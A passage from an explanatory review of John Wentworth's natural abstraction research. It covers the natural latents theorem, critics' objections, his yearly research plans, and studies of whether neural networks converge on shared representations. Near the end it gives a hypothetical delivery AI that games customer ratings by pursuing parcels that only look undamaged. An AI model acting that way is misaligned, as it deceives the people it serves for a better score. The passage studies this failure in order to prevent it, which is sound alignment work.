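An *abstraction* is a summary of a system that leaves out most of the detail and keeps what helps to predict other things. According to the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the physical world has good summaries that are far smaller than the systems they describe, and a wide variety of minds will learn many of the same ones. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a review of the programme by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, gives the example of a mouse running from a cat. The mouse has to track the cat's position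 and direction, but the movements of the cat's individual hairs never affect the mouse in a way it could predict. An animal with quite different goals would need much the same summary.

Wentworth's usual example is a gas in a box. Every collision between molecules magnifies any error in an observer's knowledge of their speeds, so detailed predictions soon become worthless. Only the gas's total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box remain useful. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) points out that this holds for an alien or a superintelligence as well as for a person, because it depends on the gas and not on the observer's mind.

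A message passed along a line of people shows why so little information survives. If each person repeats a yes-or-no message correctly 90% of the time, the message is right 66% of the time after five people and 50.6% after twenty, barely better than a coin toss. It can survive a long line only if almost everyone copies it perfectly, in which case we could learn it by asking anyone in the line. Wentworth's "Telephone Theorem" generalizes this. Over a long enough chain, information is either conserved or lost, so whatever is relevant far away must be present in many places along the way.

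### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this idea into a definition. A latent variable is *natural* over some observable parts of the world if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation.* Given the latent, the parts are independent, so someone who knows the latent learns nothing more about one part by looking at another.
- *Redundancy.* Each part is enough by itself to work out the latent.

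Suppose two delivery robots each keep a daily log of whether the bridge was open and how much their own parcels weighed. The two robots' parcels are unrelated. The bridge's status is an exact natural latent over the two logs because it can be determined from either log and accounts for everything the logs have in common.

Most interesting cases meet the conditions only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell imagine Carol flipping a biased coin in two sets of 1,000 flips. She initially considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The bias meets the mediation condition exactly, because the flips are independent given the bias. It meets the redundancy condition only approximately, because 1,000 flips of a nearly fair coin typically give its bias to within about 1.6 percentage points.

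Carol could use a cruder latent, the side that came up more often in the first batch. The second batch nearly always reveals which side this was, and Wentworth and Lorell calculate that the average remaining uncertainty is 0.058 bits. Almost all of that comes from the roughly 6% of possible coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half, for which the second batch gives little help. But the cruder latent fails the mediation condition badly. First batches with 600 and 900 heads have the same majority, yet they lead us to expect very different second batches. By a rough calculation, the batches share 3.9 bits of information, and the majority accounts for only about 0.9 of them.

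| Latent | Are the batches independent given it? | Does each batch reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The coin's bias | Yes, exactly | To within about 1.6 percentage points for a nearly fair coin |
| The majority in the first batch | No, they still share about 2.9 bits | The first does, and the second leaves 0.058 bits of doubt |

The result also depends on how we group the flips. If we treat them as 2,000 separate parts, the bias is far from redundant, because a single flip gives almost no information about it.

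### A theorem about translation

Two people can predict the same observations equally well with very different ideas of what lies behind them. Wentworth and Lorell prove when one person's latent must be recoverable from the other's. They call the two people Alice and Bob and assume that:

- Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to everything they might observe in two parts of the world.
- They agree on how to divide those observations into the two parts.
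- Each has a latent that meets the mediation condition.

Under these assumptions, Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's may be, if and only if hers is natural.

In the example of the two logs, suppose Alice's latent is the bridge's status, while Bob explains the logs by the height of the river and the habits of the bridge keeper. If Bob's latent left it uncertain whether the bridge was open, the logs' entries about the bridge would still match, so the logs would not be independent given his latent, violating the third assumption. Bob's latent must therefore determine whether the bridge was open, even if he has never thought about it in those terms.

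For the other direction, Bob can use the entire first log as his latent. It mediates trivially, because someone who already knows the first log can learn nothing more about it from the second. Alice's latent can be a function of Bob's only if it can be recovered from the first log. Bob could also have used the second log, so Alice's latent must be recoverable from either log alone, which is the redundancy condition.

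The theorem tolerates small errors. In Carol's case, it implies that once the coin's bias is known, at most 2 × 0.058 bits (about 0.12) of uncertainty remain about the majority in the first batch. This tolerance was an advance on Wentworth's earlier results, many of which held only at infinite distances. Chan, Lang and Jenner had objected that the abstractions people care about are useful at moderate distances. For example, a gear's speed matters to somebody standing next to it but not to somebody very far away.

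### What the theorem leaves open

The guarantee holds in only one direction. Alice can recover the bridge's status from Bob's latent, but not the keeper's habits from her own. If both latents are natural, each determines the other. Many parts of the world may have no natural latent.

A translation that is guaranteed to exist may still be infeasible to compute. Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that information theory does not account for how hard a computation is. Some functions are easy to calculate but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. If Bob's latent were the result of applying such a function to Alice's, it would contain the same information but be useless to her. Wentworth agreed that the theory had to cover how minds *represent* abstractions, and his 2025 update still lists this as an open problem.

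The reviewers' other main objection is that the answer depends on the choice of variables. For example, two particles on a line might either both be near +5 or both be near −5. Each particle's position reveals which side the pair is on, so that information is redundant. But a physicist could also describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. Then only the centre of mass reveals the side, so the information is no longer redundant. Wentworth replied that physical interactions are local, so space and time provide a strongly preferred way to divide up the world. One reviewer answered that a centre of mass is a perfectly reasonable variable to use. The theorem avoids this dispute by assuming that Alice and Bob agree on the parts.

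Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* lists Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation* (2025), a related theory of concepts, among the programme's outputs. Eisenstat considers how to organize information so that answering any one question requires looking up as little as possible. This allows for variables that only some of the parts share. If five robots keep logs and only two use the bridge, the bridge's status is not redundant across all five logs, but is still worth storing once for those two.

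The theorem also doesn't show that minds will use natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect that they will. A system with limited memory benefits from the smallest variable that accounts for the dependence between parts, and a system with unreliable inputs benefits from information it can get from any of them. Both reasons are plausible, but proving the claim from them would take a selection theorem. Chan, Lang and Jenner noted in 2023 that no such theorem existed for any version of the claim that minds converge, and the 2025 paper doesn't supply one.

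### Why concepts might come before goals

Alice and Bob make predictions but have no goals, so Wentworth and Lorell could prove their theorem without a theory of goals. Wentworth argues that a theory of goals, however, needs a theory of concepts.

His argument builds on the pointers problem, which is that people's goals are about latent variables in their own models of the world. In an example from *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), someone who has planted a tree wants the tree itself to be healthy, not just to believe that it is. To state this goal, we have to say what kind of thing the variable "tree" is and how it corresponds to something in the garden. We can't give a utility function's type signature until we know what it takes as input.

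"Agent" is a concept of this kind. Kosoy's score for the board-game network fell from 900 bits to about 50 when we moved the boundary around the system, and the measure does not determine which boundary is right. Wentworth hopes that a theory of abstraction would identify the parts of the world that many different minds would treat as things, and that agents would be among them.

He once tried to do without such a theory. He took equations biologists use to describe how the bacterium *E. coli* moves in response to chemicals, and looked for a simple probabilistic model embedded in them. The search was numerically unstable because the equations barely constrained the choice of model. He concluded that defining an agent as anything compactly described as maximizing expected utility leaves out constraints that people rely on when they recognize agents. One missing constraint may be that the variables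 in an agent's world model should correspond to things around the agent.

Chan, Lang and Jenner find this argument plausible but are not convinced that abstraction has to come first. They say similar reasoning would imply that nobody could do probability theory before measure theory, which supplies the spaces that random variables are defined on. Mathematicians worked on probability for more than two centuries before Andrey Kolmogorov gave it that foundation in 1933. Wentworth replied that the need for a model of abstraction becomes clear only to people who have repeatedly tried and failed to solve problems about agency, and he didn't expect outsiders to find it obvious yet.

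Judging by the measures of agency, both sides seem partly right. Kosoy defines goal-directedness for utility functions over whole histories of actions and observations, which doesn't require an account of concepts such as trees. But if the observations are camera images, specifying a goal about trees takes as many bits as defining a tree in terms of images. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by having the evaluator choose the variables that a goal may depend on. We can therefore define goals in general without a theory of concepts, but identifying the goals of a particular person or network is much harder without one.

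### The plan from 2021 to 2025

Wentworth has restated his research plan around the end of every year since 2021:

| Date | The first step | What to aim an AI at |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | "sort out our fundamental confusions about agency" | Human values, which the AI would learn |
| 1 December 2022 | "becoming generally less confused about how agents work" | Whatever good target the AI's own concepts can express |
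| 29 December 2023 | Resolve confusions about "agency and abstraction" | A target found among the AI's concepts |
| 31 December 2024 | As in 2023 | As in 2023 |
| End of 2025 | Resolve confusions about "agency and abstraction" | As in 2023 |

In 2021, *The Plan* set out to answer questions mostly about agents, such as whether *E. coli* has a world model and what any subagents inside a trained network want. But it already called abstraction "the main foundational piece", and Wentworth had spent a couple of years on the topic. He hoped to have efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions ready to demonstrate by mid-2022.

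*The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022) reports that this basically didn't happen. An attempt to compute natural abstractions failed in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world of cells on a grid, but a more limited experiment on an image-generating network went well. The larger change was that Wentworth had come to think *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, might be a better first target than the whole of human values. He now saw it as an empirical question which targets an AI's concepts can express naturally. His daily work stayed the same because he expected to need a theory of abstraction for any target.

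By the end of 2023 he was calling the second step "Retarget the Search". Researchers would find a suitable concept inside the AI and write it into the part of the network that directs its planning. In 2021 he had seen selection theorems as the next big piece after abstraction, but he now thought singular learning theory had the right conceptual picture for that part of the work. He hoped the two lines of work would combine in a "grand theorem" showing that certain structures in trained systems come to match natural abstractions in their environment.

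Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months of the next year trying to build an image editor that would let users change natural latents inside an image generator, to make edits such as moving one person's head. The editor didn't work very well, and they judged the project a major mistake because it also taught them little. At the end of 2024 Wentworth put the chance of a good outcome below 50%, down from better than even in 2021. He had largely given up hoping that the field would settle on a shared approach and speed up. A year later he described natural latents as a major foothold and said he and Lorell were looking for the next one.

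Abstraction came first in the programme in 2021 and still does, but this record doesn't support the idea that the programme gives agency a lower priority. AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an interview about this work, opens with the question of what people don't understand about agency. When a reader later asked how natural latents would help with safety, Wentworth answered that the path was to work out "the whole damn core of the theory of agency" and then apply it. The order of work and the underlying aim have hardly changed, although the target for alignment and the mathematics he expects to use for selection have.

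The second step also depends on agency. A search can be retargeted only if the AI has a general-purpose search that takes its goal as an input. In the agent structure problem, Wentworth wants to prove that this separate component exists. He acknowledges the assumption in his 2023 plan. If it is false, he still expects a theory of abstraction to give researchers much better tools for interpreting networks, but they would need another way to steer those networks.

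### Whether networks share representations

The best-known evidence for convergence comes from comparisons between networks. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, the idea that networks trained on different kinds of data and for different purposes converge on a shared statistical model of reality. Wentworth and Lorell cite this work as a sign that modern networks largely share the same internal concepts.

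Huh's team compared image models with language models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each pair, the image model finds the ten most similar pictures and the language model finds the ten most similar captions. The score is the share of the ten that match. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated this with one model of each kind and got a score of 0.135, compared with about 0.01 by chance. When the ten were drawn from 15 million pairs, the score fell to 0.008.

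A small collection may contain only a few cars, so both models pick those as neighbours. In a large one, the image model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement held steady when they set the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection's size. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. More capable language models had seemed to agree better with image models, but this trend levelled off for recent ones.

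Some of the original evidence was also a statistical artefact. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) shuffled the pairs to measure how similar two networks look by chance. Wider networks score higher by chance on several common measures. Deeper ones do too, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. After correcting for both effects, Gröger and colleagues found that agreement about the overall arrangement largely disappeared. The networks still agreed about which items are neighbours, but not about how far apart they are. Koepke and colleagues suspect that the remaining agreement is also coarse, since ten neighbours out of 1,024 is a broad category.

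The natural abstraction hypothesis roughly predicts coarse agreement. Temperature is a natural latent because it leaves out the details of individual molecules, and two minds could share the concept "car" while disagreeing about which cars are most alike. But overlap between neighbours doesn't test for mediation or redundancy. People also took the photographs and wrote the captions, so the shared categories may partly reflect what people find worth recording.

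Other results suggest that the environment doesn't fully determine which representations a model learns. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) concludes that the training procedure and objective decide which similarities appear reliably across training runs. Chan, Lang and Jenner cite an experiment in which small networks learned different representations of the same algebra task, even with the same design and the same order of training data. Researchers have mostly compared models of still images and text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that they have hardly examined models that predict the results of actions, which are the most relevant to agents.

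A more capable mind might also use summaries that people can't. One reader of the 2025 update observed that nobody can explain intuitively why methanol freezes at −98°C rather than −96°C, because the answer depends on too many interactions at once. Textbooks therefore leave the explanation out. A mind that could follow all those interactions might have concepts for them that have no human equivalent.

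### Why language models are a hard case

Replying to the reader who asked how natural latents would help with safety, Wentworth also warned that anyone trying to apply them directly to language models is probably "very deeply confused" about abstraction, language and agency. He wants to understand patterns in the physical world, and text is already a high-level representation, far removed from it.

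If we cut a French rental contract in half, either half shows that the document is a contract in French, and these facts account for much of what the halves have in common. Representing them would help a network predict text. But they are facts about the document, and the theorem doesn't connect them to the flat or its tenant.

For this reason Wentworth prefers to study image generators, where a researcher has to work up from pixels to people and dogs. Others replied that images are messy, while text maps much more directly onto the concepts people use. Wentworth answered that he needs to understand the step from the world to those concepts. His choice makes sense for building the theory, but leaves it furthest from language models, the systems people most want to inspect. Someone who finds a structure inside a language model that meets both conditions can't yet conclude that it represents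 anything outside the text.

### Knowing a concept and pursuing it

Even if an AI shared all our concepts, we wouldn't know which of them it was pursuing, as Wentworth accepts. In his 2023 plan, he considers "alignment by default", the hope that AIs will learn human concepts anyway and that ordinary training with rewards will then lead them to pursue the right ones. He expects AIs to learn the concepts, but gives the whole idea only about a 10% chance of working.

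If an AI already shares our concepts, specifying one of them takes little information. Picking one concept out of a million takes only about 20 bits, far fewer than defining "undamaged parcel" from scratch, but picking the wrong one takes no more. Suppose customers rate a delivery AI and can't see whether an item has cracked inside its sealed box. The AI has one concept for parcels that arrive undamaged and another for parcels that customers believe are undamaged. Whenever the two differ, the AI gets higher ratings by pursuing the second. People understand both concepts, so agreement between human and AI concepts does not prevent this mistake.

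This is why Wentworth would rather write a goal into the network than train it in with rewards. To do so, researchers would have to find both the right concept and the place where the AI's planning gets its goal. A theory of abstraction might help them find the concept. Where planning gets its goal is a question about agent structure, and it may have no answer in a system that is goal-directed in Carlsmith's "messy" sense, with many habits and drives instead of one stored goal.

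An AI may also lack the right concept. A commenter on the 2025 update argued that ideas such as love and humour may depend on how human minds work, so an AI built differently might not find them natural. The commenter added that people's values change as they learn and reflect, in ways that probably depend on the same features of their minds. An AI that had copied today's concept of a good life might therefore apply it to new situations quite differently than people would. This objection is strongest against aiming at human values as a whole, and matters less for a target such as corrigibility if that turns out to have the simple core that some theorists suspect.

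Shared concepts could still help evaluators find out what an AI wants. An evaluator who uses MacDermott and colleagues' measure currently has to guess which variables to include. A method for identifying an AI's concepts would supply a much longer list, perhaps including the useless keys that the grid-world model kept collecting. The evaluator would then have to score the AI's behaviour against each concept, because the list alone wouldn't show which ones mattered to the AI.
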